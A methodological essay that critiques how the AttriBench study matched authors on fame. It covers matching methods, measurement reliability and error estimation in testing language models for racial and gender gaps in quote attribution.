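After matching, the groups' average fame differs by at most 0.0017 in the intersectional dataset and 0.0006 in the multirace dataset, down from about 0.5 in each. Individual matches are much looser. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a reference author and a partner is 0.30 in the intersectional dataset and 0.31 in the multirace dataset, or about a factor of two in search hits.

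The acceptance rule allows far larger differences. All three partners can each differ from the reference author by almost 1 on the logarithmic scale, or nearly tenfold. If two partners match the reference author exactly, the third can differ by up to √3, or about 1.73, which is a factor of about 54.

The figure of 0.30 combines all three comparison groups, so one of them could still be poorly matched. This is most likely for Black men, because the algorithm uses half of them and has few left to choose from near the end of a run. If they accounted for all the error, their typical difference would be 0.30 × √3 = 0.52, a factor of 3.3, and the White authors would match almost perfectly. Reporting the figure separately for each group would show whether any group is poorly matched.

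Another likely cause is the order of priorities in step 3. The algorithm searches up the list until it finds an author in the same quote bin, however far away that is. It can skip an author with seven quotes and almost identical fame and choose one with eight quotes and ten times as many hits.

When two groups have the same average fame, differences in fame between individual authors cancel out if accuracy rises with fame in a straight line, but not if it rises in a curve. Suppose a model names the right author for 5% of quotes at a fame of 4, 15% at 5 and 45% at 6, whatever the author's group. Every author in group A has a fame of 5, so accuracy for that group is 15%. Half of group B has a fame of 4 and half has a fame of 6, so its accuracy is (5 + 45) / 2 = 25%. Accuracy differs by ten percentage points, even though both groups have an average fame of 5 and the model treats them alike.

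For a curve like this one, the size of the false gap is

false gap ≈ ½ × curvature × difference in variance

Curvature is how much the slope changes for each unit of fame. Here accuracy rises by 10 points over the first unit and 30 over the second, so the curvature is 20. Fame has a variance of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, which gives ½ × 20 × 1 = 10 points.

This formula gives a rough idea of the problem's size in AttriBench. If differences within matches are unrelated to the reference author's fame, they add about 0.30² = 0.09 to a comparison group's variance. On the invented curve, this would create a false gap of 0.9 points. The gap would be larger if famous reference authors tended to have even more famous partners and obscure ones even more obscure partners.

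On the same curve, the variances would have to differ by 1.0 to explain all of White men's ten-point lead in the best models. Berman and colleagues plotted the groups' fame distributions and found them broadly alike, so a difference that large is very unlikely. Smaller gaps, such as the one or two points between other groups, deserve more caution.

The same problem appears in simulated medical data. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) simulated a treatment with no effect and matched patients on two background factors. Matching made the averages of both factors almost equal, but the treatment still appeared to change the outcome by 0.35 because the matching had ignored how the two factors interacted. Including their product reduced the false effect to 0.02.

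Comparing the variances would have exposed the problem, because for each factor the variance among treated patients was only 0.65 times that among untreated patients. Austin recommends checking these ratios, comparing the minimum, quartiles, median and maximum of each group, and plotting the full distributions. A quote test could report all of these for fame in a small table.

### One run out of a hundred

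Greedy matching can give different results from the same data when only the random order of matching changes. Komen, Belitser and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates*, repeated it 1,000 times on the same simulated patients. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.5. With 500 patients, estimates of that multiplier ranged from 0.53 to 10. With 10,000 patients and the same rates of treatment and outcome, they ranged from 1.21 to 1.95.

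Those runs picked partners at random from all the patients within the allowed distance. With 10,000 patients, choosing the nearest partner instead narrowed the range to 1.46–1.57. AttriBench's intersectional dataset draws on 12,351 authors and uses the first eligible author above the target, so its results are probably relatively stable.

To keep researchers from picking a convenient matching order, Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) recommend, in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, either matching from the lowest propensity score to the highest or using the median result of many runs in random order. They also urge researchers to choose the method in advance.

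Berman and colleagues tested models on a single run, which can't show how much the gaps depend on the order. A tester could find out by collecting a model's answers once for every quote in the unmatched collection, then using them to calculate the gap in each of the 100 runs without further queries.

### Other ways to match on fame

The simplest change would be to tighten the limit on differences in fame, which would make matched authors more alike but leave fewer of them. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means* (Austin, 2010) found in simulations that a limit of 0.2 standard deviations removed at least 98% of the bias and kept the total error near its minimum. That study matched patients on their estimated chance of treatment, so the figure is only a rule of thumb for fame.

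If fame had a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, the limit would be 0.16, or a factor of 1.4. Differences that small, if unrelated to fame, would create a false gap of at most about a quarter of a point on the invented curve. The tester should apply the limit to each partner separately and search both above and below the reference author's fame. The tester should also drop the offset, because the offset moves the target away from the closest match.

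The drawback is that a reference author needs a close partner in all three groups. If each group has a close partner for 95% of reference authors, independently of the other groups, only 0.95³ ≈ 86% can stay. Scotina and Gutman warn that a single limit for everyone can discard many reference members this way.

Optimal matching avoids some of these losses by choosing all the pairs together. Suppose two Black women have fame scores of 5.0 and 5.3, and the only available White men have scores of 5.2 and 4.6. A greedy algorithm that starts with the first woman pairs her with the nearest man, at 5.2, which leaves the second woman with the man at 4.6, a difference of 0.7. Optimal matching pairs 5.0 with 4.6 and 5.3 with 5.2, so the largest difference is 0.4.

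*Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* compares optimal and greedy matching on real patients from a delirium study, matched on age and a cognitive score. When both could differ by up to five units, optimal matching found 39 pairs and greedy matching found 34. With a limit of four units, optimal matching found 34 pairs and greedy matching found 32.

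Scotina and colleagues note that optimal matching across more than two groups is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always finds the best solution. AttriBench's problem is easier because it measures every difference from the reference author. A tester who keeps all the reference authors can match each of the other groups to them separately, and standard software solves these two-group problems quickly.

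Optimal matching also helps when accuracy doesn't rise with fame in a straight line. In *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, Jin (2026) studied matching that minimizes the total squared difference between partners and proved that, for up to three continuous factors, the remaining imbalance becomes negligible next to sampling error as the sample grows. This holds for the average of any sufficiently smooth function of the factors, so the tester doesn't need to know how accuracy rises with fame. With four factors, the guarantee can fail.

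The proof requires many possible partners near every member of the smaller group. White authors probably meet this condition in AttriBench, since white women alone outnumber Black women almost five to one. Black men outnumber Black women only 1.7 to one, so they may be too scarce at some levels of fame.

A tester can also divide fame into levels and take the same number of authors from each group at every level, without pairing individual authors. *Network Flow Methods for the Minimum Covariates Imbalance Problem* (2020) shows that this gives the best possible balance across the levels when there is only one factor. To balance quote counts as well, the tester can do the same within each combination of fame level and range of quote counts.

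Other tests of language models divide their subjects by popularity. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) splits 995 public figures into thirds by Wikipedia page views. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the most and least visited fifths of Wikipedia pages in 13 models. In ten of the models, popularity affected whether a stored fact could be recalled much more than whether the fact was stored. An average over all the facts would have hidden this difference.

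Grouping authors by level of fame has a similar advantage for quote attribution, because the tester can report the gap at each level. The tester can also keep every author and weight the levels to suit the question. In the earlier example, weighting the gaps by Black women's shares gives 5.4 points, and weighting them by White men's shares gives 8.6.

However, a level that runs from 10,000 to 100,000 hits still allows a tenfold difference between authors, and White men may cluster near the top while Black women cluster near the bottom. Narrowing the levels to 0.2 on the logarithmic scale reduces the largest possible difference to a factor of 1.6, but some of the highest levels may then contain no Black women.

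For a collection like AttriBench's, I would use narrow levels for the main result, since they balance the whole distribution of fame and show where the gap is largest. Optimal matching within a tight limit would be a good second analysis. If the two gave clearly different gaps, the result would depend on how the authors were matched.

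## Running the test and reading the gaps

Matching determines which quotes a model is given. The size of the gaps also depends on how the prompt is worded, whether it contains the answer, and what the tester counts as a failure.

### Two million answers

Berman and colleagues gave 11 models a direct prompt and an indirect one. The indirect prompt asked the model to "briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written". Both prompts came with a standing instruction to answer in one sentence.

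The researchers ran each prompt with and without evidence. To build the evidence, they converted every quote in the dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looked up the five quotes nearest to the one being tested. The nearest was always the quote itself. The prompt with evidence listed all five quotes with their authors, so it contained the right name along with the names for four similar quotes.

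Each of the 11 models answered every prompt three times, at a setting that lets answers vary as they do in ordinary use. With 15,620 quotes and four versions of the prompt, that comes to about two million answers. A program searched each answer for names and sorted it into right author, wrong author or no author. A second model checked 1,000 of these decisions, and the researchers report 99% accuracy. The program looked for anything resembling an author's name, so if a summary mentioned only the recipient of a letter, it could count the recipient as a wrong author.

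Berman and colleagues turned off reasoning, the text that many models write before answering, or set it to low for GPT-OSS-120B, where it can't be turned off. This probably lowered the scores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The gains were largest for rare facts and for questions that reverse the order of the original text. Asking who wrote a quote is a reversed question if most pages put the author's name first, as in "Alice Walker wrote". *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps with facts mostly by aiding recall, not by breaking the question into steps, and suggests that related facts in the reasoning text make the answer easier to retrieve. Neither study shows whether reasoning would narrow the gaps between groups of equally famous authors, so a tester should run the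 quotes with and without it.

The models also had no web search, which many people now use with them. The models are no longer new. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4.6 Sonnet in early 2026, and the oldest model in the test, Mixtral-8x7B, dates from 2023.

Evidence about later models comes from a different task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to its author's age and gender. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, where chance was 33%. When Lee removed the list of labels and asked for an age, Claude's success with the 17-year-old's answer fell from 92% to 26%, and GPT's from 50% to 17%. These drops suggest that results from tests with a list of candidates shouldn't be applied to tests without one, though three texts aren't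 enough to predict how these models would score on AttriBench.

### White men's lead

On the intersectional dataset, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of quotes after a direct prompt and 13.0% after an indirect one. On the four-race dataset, the figures were 22.6% and 11.0%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well after direct prompts. At least six of the other models stayed below 10% on both datasets, and GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest, scored under 2%.

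GPT-5.1's answers on the intersectional dataset, without evidence, divide as follows:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: right author | 34.0% | 25.0% | 22.9% | 24.8% |
| Direct: wrong author | 57.1% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Direct: no author | 8.9% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Indirect: right author | 18.3% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Indirect: wrong author | 34.6% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 24.7% |
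| Indirect: no author | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |

(The wrong-author rates are what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.)

After a direct prompt, accuracy is 9 to 11 points higher for White men, and the gap for Claude 4.6 Sonnet is about the same. All 11 models identified White men significantly more accurately than every other group with both prompts. In the four-race dataset, accuracy was significantly highest for White authors in every model except GPT-OSS-120B, which got almost nothing right for any group. Nine of the models named White authors correctly at least twice as often as either Latino or Asian authors.

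In Berman and colleagues' plotted figures for GPT-5.1, accuracy is highest for White men, with no clear order among the other three groups. Black men score lowest after a direct prompt, and the three groups are nearly tied after an indirect one. These figures don't support the paper's statement that Black women consistently have the lowest accuracy.

### Not knowing and not saying

After an indirect prompt, all 11 models left out the author least often when the author was a White man. Averaged over the models, the omission rate was 47% for White men, 57% for White women, 58% for Black men and 61% for Black women.

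AttriBench's term "suppression" suggests that the model can identify the author but leaves the name out. This is sometimes true. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly named Alice Walker as the author of one quote when asked directly, but left her out when asked for the quote's context. In other cases, the model may not have been able to identify the author, and the omission rate doesn't distinguish these cases from suppression.

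Suppose a model can correctly attribute 40% of group A's quotes and 20% of group B's. After an indirect prompt, it names the author for half of the quotes it can attribute in each group, and gives no name for the rest. Its omission rate is 80% for group A and 90% for group B. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many quotes it can attribute, because it names the authors it can identify at the same rate in both groups.

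A better measure would count omissions only among quotes that the model attributes correctly when asked. The tester sends each quote with the direct prompt several times, keeps the quotes for which the model names the right author every time, and then measures how often the model gives no name for them under the indirect prompt. In the example above, this measure gives 50% for both groups.

The published figures allow a rough version for GPT-5.1. Dividing its indirect accuracy by its direct accuracy gives the share of known authors that it still credits when nobody asks:

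| | Right when asked | Right when not asked | Share still credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 34.0% | 18.3% | 54% |
| White women | 25.0% | 11.2% | 45% |
| Black men | 22.9% | 11.3% | 49% |
| Black women | 24.8% | 11.4% | 46% |

This assumes that the model would also have named these authors if asked, which is only approximately true because its answers vary randomly. White men are still ahead, but by 4 to 9 points, compared with gaps of 13 to 17 points in omission. Indirect accuracy is 6.9 points higher for White men than for Black women. Four to five of those points come from the difference in direct accuracy, and two to three come from the difference in the share still credited. Even those two to three points may partly reflect knowledge, because a model can name two authors when asked even if it learned one attribution better than the other.

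GPT-5.1 omitted the author 16.8 percentage points less often for White men's quotes than for Black women's. It gave the right name 6.9 points more often and a wrong name 9.9 points more often, so wrong names account for most of the difference in omission. A lower omission rate therefore does not mean that White men get proportionately more credit.

How often a model omits the author depends heavily on the model's style and on the instructions. GPT-5.1 scores higher than Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after direct prompts (26.7% against 22.5%) but lower after indirect ones (13.0% against 16.4%), because Kimi leaves out the author much less often. The one-sentence limit probably raises omission in every model, since the name and the context have to fit in the same sentence. Berman and colleagues measure only whether the choice to name the author varies with the author's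 race and gender. They don't claim that naming the author is the correct reply to the indirect prompt.

### When the prompt contains the name

Supplying the author removes most of the uncertainty about what the model knows. With evidence and a direct prompt, the models were almost always right, so they could read the name and use it. With evidence and an indirect prompt, suppression rates fall sharply, even though they now include wrong names:

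| | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 3.6% | 1.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% | 15.1% |
| White women | 3.6% | 2.2% | 20.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Black men | 4.6% | 0.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% | 21.1% |
| Black women | 3.9% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 8.4% | 25.6% |

White men have a significantly lower rate than every other group in only three of the 11 models, the last three in the table. In the four-race dataset, White authors have a significantly lower rate than every other group in six models. The average rate across all 11 models in that dataset is about 8% for White authors, 10% for Black authors and 13% for Latino and Asian authors.

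At one end of the table, GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women drops from 16.8 points without evidence to 0.3 with it. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from missing knowledge, although rates this close to zero leave little room for any gap. At the other end, Llama-4 Maverick's gap is 13.0 points without evidence and still 10.5 when the name is in the prompt. This is the strongest sign in AttriBench that some models treat equally famous authors differently when choosing whom to mention. It doesn't fully rule out knowledge as the cause, because a model may be more likely to mention a name it recognizes from training.

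The researchers nearly removed the problem by adding "mentioning the author if relevant" to the indirect prompt. Accuracy with evidence rose to between 97% and 100% for every group in the intersectional dataset, in all 11 models. Llama-4 Maverick, which had omitted or misnamed a quarter of the Black women, named 99.1% of them with the new prompt. A developer whose product retrieves sources can probably get most of this benefit by adding a similar line to its instructions.

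The same prompt does little to narrow the gap when the model has to rely on memory. With this prompt and no evidence, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 23.3% for White men and about 15% for each of the other groups. In the four-race dataset, it was 21% for White authors, 15% for Black authors and 10% for Latino and Asian authors.

### Who gets the credit for a wrong answer

When asked directly, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name for more than half of the quotes in every group. Accuracy shows which authors lost credit for their quotes, but not who was credited instead.

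Suppose groups A and B have 100 quotes each, and the model's answers go to these people:

| | Right author | Wrong author from A | Wrong author from B | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 100 quotes | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| B's 100 quotes | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 |

The accuracy gap is ten points, but authors from group A receive 30 + 40 + 35 = 105 credits for the 100 quotes they wrote, and authors from group B receive 20 + 10 + 15 = 45. If the wrong answers had been split equally between the two groups, the accuracy gap would be the same, but the totals would be 80 and 70. A tester should therefore publish a table like this one with the real groups. This requires labeling people who aren't in the dataset, but a few hundred names probably account for most of the wrong answers.

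Fame alone would cause some imbalance in the totals, since a model that guesses will tend to name well-known people. A fair baseline is the mix of groups among the most famous quoted authors. If White men make up 60% of those authors and receive 60% of the wrong credits, the model is only reproducing the imbalance in its training text, but a share of 80% would need another explanation.

Wrong answers may also stay within the true author's group. Lee describes an audit by Wyss and Overdorf (2025) of software that identifies who wrote social media posts. The software showed no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates. When the true author was removed, its wrong guesses tended to share that person's demographics. If language models guess in a similar way, a Black woman could lose credit for her line to a more famous Black woman, and the total credited to Black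 women would not fall.

Research on forensic software has produced a measure of how unevenly wrong attributions fall on individuals. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, studied systems that compare an unsigned text with the writing of thousands of known authors and rank the likeliest candidates. An innocent person near the top of the list may come under suspicion, so the risk ought to be spread evenly. Their index is

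MAUIₖ = Σ max(0, cⱼ − Eₖ) / [k × (N − Eₖ)]

N is the number of unsigned texts, cⱼ is the number of times candidate j appears in the top k, and Eₖ is the expected number, rounded up, for each candidate if the rankings were random. Only candidates who appear more than Eₖ times add to the sum. The index is 0 when there are no such candidates and 1 when the same k candidates fill the top k for every text.

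More accurate systems were not reliably fairer. On Reddit comments, a system called LUAR placed the true author in the top eight 82% of the time and had an index of 0.12 for the top ten. Another, Wegmann, found the true author 8% of the time and had an index of 0.09. A third, SBERT, was right 15% of the time and had an index of 0.31, and it placed one candidate in the top ten 39 times as often as expected. Candidates whose embeddings lay closest to the average of all the authors were at greatest risk. A tester therefore can't assume that a model with higher accuracy on quotes also spreads its mistakes more evenly.

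In a quote test, k is 1 because the model gives one name, and being named by mistake is usually a benefit. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers spread over ten authors, so an even split would be ten each. If one author receives 60, the index is (60 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.56. But a real quote test has no fixed list of candidates, so the expected number is hard to define. The share of wrong answers that go to the ten most frequently named people is simpler and nearly as informative. Neither figure shows which groups benefit, and Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did not use demographic data, so the table of credits by group is still necessary.

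### Fewer independent quotes than it seems

A gap also needs a margin of error. Each group in the intersectional dataset has 1,991 quotes, but they come from 742 authors. A model that recalls one of an author's quotes is more likely to recall another, so a second quote by the same author adds less information than a quote by a new author.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

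design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of quotes per author and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two quotes by the same author. AttriBench has 1,991 quotes from 742 authors, or about 2.7 per author. Assuming ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 1.7 × 0.3 = 1.5. The 1,991 quotes then carry about as much information as 1,320 independent ones, and the margin of error is 23% wider than if the quotes were independent.

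The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because authors contribute from one to ten quotes each, and those with many have a disproportionate influence. Replacing m in the formula with the average plus the variance divided by the average accounts for this. With a standard deviation of two quotes per author, again an assumption, m becomes 2.7 + 4 / 2.7 = 4.2 and the design effect is about 2.

A tester who has the answers doesn't need to assume a correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that takes it from the data:

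clustered error = √[ SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of quotes, s is the score on a quote and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different quotes by the same author, and it grows when an author's quotes tend to be all easy or all hard. On tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found clustered standard errors from 1.1 to 3 times as large as ordinary ones. The largest ratio came from a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

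Repeated answers to the same quote are not independent either. AttriBench has almost 6,000 answers per group for each prompt, but treating them as separate observations would make the estimated error far too small. Averaging the three answers to each quote first, as Berman and colleagues did, avoids this. In an example where Miller spreads the difficulty of the questions evenly from 0 to 1, using three answers instead of one cuts the variance by 44%, while an unlimited number would cut it by only 67%. Reducing it further requires more quotes, preferably by new authors.

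White men's lead in accuracy remains clear after these corrections. GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women is 9.2 points. With one answer per quote and a design effect of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 13 points. The 1.9-point gap between Black women and Black men is well within the margin of error.

Some of the smaller gaps are less certain. Berman and colleagues tested differences between groups with a t-test and don't mention clustering by author. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's suppression rate with evidence is 4.9% for White men and 6.2% for Black men, a difference they mark as significant. With 1,991 independent quotes per group and one answer each, the standard error would be 0.73 points, so a gap of 1.3 points would fall just short of significance. Averaging three answers reduces the error, but clustering increases it, so this gap may or may not be significant. GPT-OSS-120B's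 gaps of five points or more should remain significant.

Agreement among the 11 models is also weaker evidence than 11 separate experiments would be, because all the models were tested on the same quotes and the same questions tend to be easy for different models. If the White men's quotes in the chosen run happened to be unusually well known, every model would show the same false advantage for White men.

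A bootstrap can deal with most of these problems together. The tester draws 742 matched sets at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and keeps each set's four authors with all their quotes and answers. The tester then calculates the gap, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To test whether one model has a larger gap than another, the tester should calculate both models' gaps from the same draws and look at the difference, so that luck in the choice of quotes affects both alike. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles clustered errors and paired comparisons for language model tests.

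## Checking what the matching leaves uncontrolled

In AttriBench's intersectional dataset, the matched White men and Black women have almost the same average number of search hits, yet GPT-5.1's accuracy with a direct prompt is about ten points higher for the White men. Residual confounding, the part of a confounder's influence that remains after matching, could explain some of this gap. Search hits measure fame imperfectly, so authors with equal hits may not be equally famous. They may also differ in unmatched ways, such as when they lived or what work they did. Berman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

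### Equal hits, unequal fame

Suppose a White man and a Black woman each have 100,000 search hits. White men in the unmatched collection average about 180,000 hits and Black women about 59,000, so his count is below his group's average and hers is above. Because search counts measure fame with some error, a count below the group's average is more often too low, and a count above it is more often too high. Among authors with 100,000 hits, the White men are therefore more famous on average than the Black women.

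The size of the difference takes two lines to derive. Let w be the logarithm of an author's hits, T the author's true fame on the same scale, and μ the average for the author's group. The reliability r is the share of the variation in w within a group that reflects true fame and not random error. The best estimate of an author's fame lies between the author's own count and the group's average:

expected T = r × w + (1 − r) × μ

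For two authors with the same w, the first term cancels, which leaves

difference in true fame = (1 − r) × (μ_A − μ_B)

Before matching, white men averaged 0.486 higher than Black women on the base-10 logarithmic scale of hits. With a reliability of 0.85, a fame gap of 0.15 × 0.486 = 0.073 remains after matching, which is a factor of 1.18. If a white man and a Black woman each have 100,000 hits, his fame corresponds to about 109,000 hits and hers to about 92,000.

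Psychologists have known about this effect since 1942, when Thorndike's *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment* showed that people matched across unequal populations still differ systematically. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* (Eriksson and Häggström, 2014) simulated 105 children whose ability did not change between two tests. A second trait was related to ability, and luck caused half of the remaining variation in scores. In more than 98% of 1,000 simulations, the trait falsely appeared to predict improvement among children with equal first scores.

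Ham and Miratrix (2022) derived the same expression in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, while studying schools that had lost their principals. They multiply it by the slope of the outcome to get the bias in the final comparison. In their model, matching on a noisy measure still leaves less bias than a raw comparison, as long as the measure has some reliability. The model assumes a straight-line relationship, random errors and the same spread in both groups.

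### How reliable search hits are

The figure of 0.85 comes from the correlation between search hits and name counts in Dolma. If two measures are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their correlation equals the reliability of each. But both of these measures count appearances of a name, so a common name inflates both.

Suppose 65% of the variation in each count reflects true fame, 20% comes from errors that the two counts share, and 15% comes from errors specific to that count. The counts still have a correlation of 0.85, but their reliability is only 0.65, so matching leaves a difference of 0.17, more than twice the earlier estimate. To measure reliability more directly, a tester could remove namesakes by hand from the counts for 200 authors. Within each group, the squared correlation between the raw and corrected counts estimates the reliability, although even a corrected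 count only approximates how often an author appears in a model's training data.

When the reliability is uncertain, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed values. For White men and Black women, the results are these:

| Reliability | Fame difference left (log₁₀) | As a ratio | Slope needed to explain 10 points | Points explained at a measured slope of 9 |
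|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 1.06 | 412 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.073 | 1.18 | 137 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.146 | 1.40 | 69 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.243 | 1.75 | 41 | 4.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.340 | 2.19 | 29 | 10.2 |

The fourth column shows how many points accuracy would have to rise for each tenfold increase in true fame. At a reliability of 0.85, it is 137 points, which is impossible because accuracy can't rise by more than 100. At 0.5, it is 41 points, so accuracy would have to rise by 82 points between authors with 10,000 hits' worth of fame and authors with a million, but GPT-5.1's average accuracy is only 27%.

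The last column assumes that a tester would measure a slope of nine points per tenfold increase in search hits, which is the slope estimated earlier against exposure for a model that scores 25%. Random errors in the hits flatten the measured slope, so the slope against true fame is 9 / r. When the reliability r is 0.5, that slope is 18 points, and 18 × 0.243 = 4.4 points. Berman and colleagues plotted accuracy against hits for every model, so a tester can replace the nine points with each model's own slope.

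Errors in the counts could explain a ten-point lead only if their reliability were about 0.3. Since the two counts have a correlation of 0.85, shared errors would then have to cause more than half of the variation in both. That is implausible for public figures, so noise in the fame measure probably explains only a point or two of White men's lead. Gaps of one or two points between the other groups are much less certain.

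A bias that affects a whole group is worse than random noise, because matching doesn't reduce it at all. In the four-race dataset, White and Asian authors differed by 0.499 before matching. Matching reduces the difference to 0.115 if the reliability is 0.77, which is the correlation between the two counts in that dataset. If shared names also inflate Asian authors' counts by an average of 0.10 relative to White authors' counts, the difference grows by the full 0.10, to 0.215. The White authors would then be about 1.6 times as famous as the Asian authors matched with them.

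### Why more quotes don't help

Westfall and Yarkoni give the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which are correlated because both rise on hot days, though neither causes the other. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperatures reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and the false relationship was statistically significant 92% of the time.

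Collecting more data makes such false findings more likely, because the bias stays the same size while the margin of error shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, fairly weak correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate is 25% instead of the intended 5%.

The standard error of GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women is about 1.8 points, so a bias of 0.8 points would rarely produce a significant result by itself. With 100 times as many authors, the standard error would be about 0.18 points, and the same bias would look highly significant. A tester with a very large dataset should therefore rely less on significance and compare the gap with the bias that noise could produce.

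Westfall and Yarkoni also report that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to an assumption that the predictor and the control variable are equally reliable. When the predictor is free of error, a less reliable control always leaves more confounding. AttriBench is close to this case, since the hand check found wrong race or gender labels for only 1% of authors, so a less reliable measure of fame should leave more confounding.

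Combining several measures reduces noise. If search hits and Dolma counts each have a reliability of 0.85 and independent errors, putting them on the same scale and averaging them gives a reliability of 0.92, and the difference left after matching falls from 0.073 to 0.039. The improvement is much smaller when the measures share errors. In the example with a true reliability of 0.65, averaging raises the reliability only to 0.70.

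A tester can also match on an estimate of true fame. *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates* (2019) replaces a noisy measure with the expected true value given everything observed, including group membership, and shows that this balances the average of the true factor between groups. To apply this to fame, the tester would use the first formula above to move each author's score toward the average for that author's group. The White man with 100,000 hits would count as having 109,000, and his match would be a Black woman whose adjusted count is also 109,000. The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed reliability, so it works best as a second analysis.

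### Traits that nobody matched

Even if authors were matched on a perfect measure of fame, they would still differ in other ways. Any other trait that is more common in one group and makes authors easier to recall creates a false gap between the groups. The size of this gap is the difference between the groups in how common the trait is, multiplied by the difference in recall between authors with and without it.

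Suppose half of the matched White men died before 1950, compared with a tenth of the Black women, and a model's recall is 20 points higher for authors who died before then. The difference in era would create a false gap of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points between the two groups.

The same calculation shows how strong a trait must be to explain a known gap. A trait that raises recall by 20 points would have to be 50 percentage points more common among White men to explain a ten-point lead. A trait that raises recall by less than ten points can't explain the whole lead, however much more common it is among White men.

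Matched groups may still differ in when their authors lived. A nineteenth-century essayist and a living senator may have equal search hits, but the essayist's books are out of copyright, and people have had much longer to repeat her best lines. Wikidata lists birth years for many authors, so a tester can compare the distribution of birth years across groups, then recalculate the gap using only authors born after, say, 1930.

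Occupation also matters, because people quote philosophers more than equally famous footballers. The simplest test is to compare writers only with writers and athletes only with athletes.

A quote's subject can make its author easier or harder for a model to identify. A model guessing who wrote a line about Black womanhood has fewer plausible authors to choose from, which helps it identify Maya Angelou but makes it more likely to misattribute a lesser-known poet's line. A line about success could be by almost anyone. Berman and colleagues already have an embedding for every quote, which a tester could use to group quotes by subject and compare authors within each group.

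Translation could matter most in the four-race dataset. Gabriel García Márquez wrote in Spanish, and one of his sentences may circulate in several English versions, each with fewer copies than a single original would have. A model might do well on the Spanish sentence and fail on the English one. The tester can record each author's original language, recalculate the gap using only authors who wrote in English, and test the model on the other authors' quotes in both English and the original language. If Latino and Asian authors score much better in the original language, part of their deficit comes from translation.

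Quotes also differ in how distinctive they are. Thousands of people could have written "Never give up on your dreams", while an odd metaphor usually has one author. Distinctiveness can be rated by people who don't know the authors. Using the probability the tested model assigns to the wording would mix distinctiveness with recall, because the model also assigns high probability to sentences it has memorized. Quote length and word rarity are substitutes that are easier to obtain than ratings.

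Some of these traits, such as occupation, may reflect discrimination, so a tester should report the gap both with and without controlling for each one.

AttriBench is too small to match authors exactly on all five traits. With four categories per trait, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations but only 742 authors per group.

### Matching on hundreds of traits at once

Field and colleagues solved a larger version of this problem by pairing each Wikipedia biography in a target group with a similar one from a comparison group. Their dataset had 444,045 biographies of living people and 209,613 category labels, such as "American short story writers", averaging about nine labels per biography.

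Counting shared labels doesn't work well, because "Living people" says almost nothing about a person. Field and colleagues therefore gave rare labels more weight. They also had to correct for the number of labels. An article with 30 labels shares some with almost anyone, but dividing by the number of labels goes too far and favors articles with very few. Their solution was to divide by a compromise:

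divisor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × number of labels

The pivot is 9.3, the average number of labels, and they set the slope to 0.3 after trying different values on separate data. The divisor is then 15.5 for an article with 30 labels and 8.0 for one with five. The first is about twice the second, whereas dividing by the number of labels alone would make it six times as large. They discarded pairs that shared fewer than two labels.

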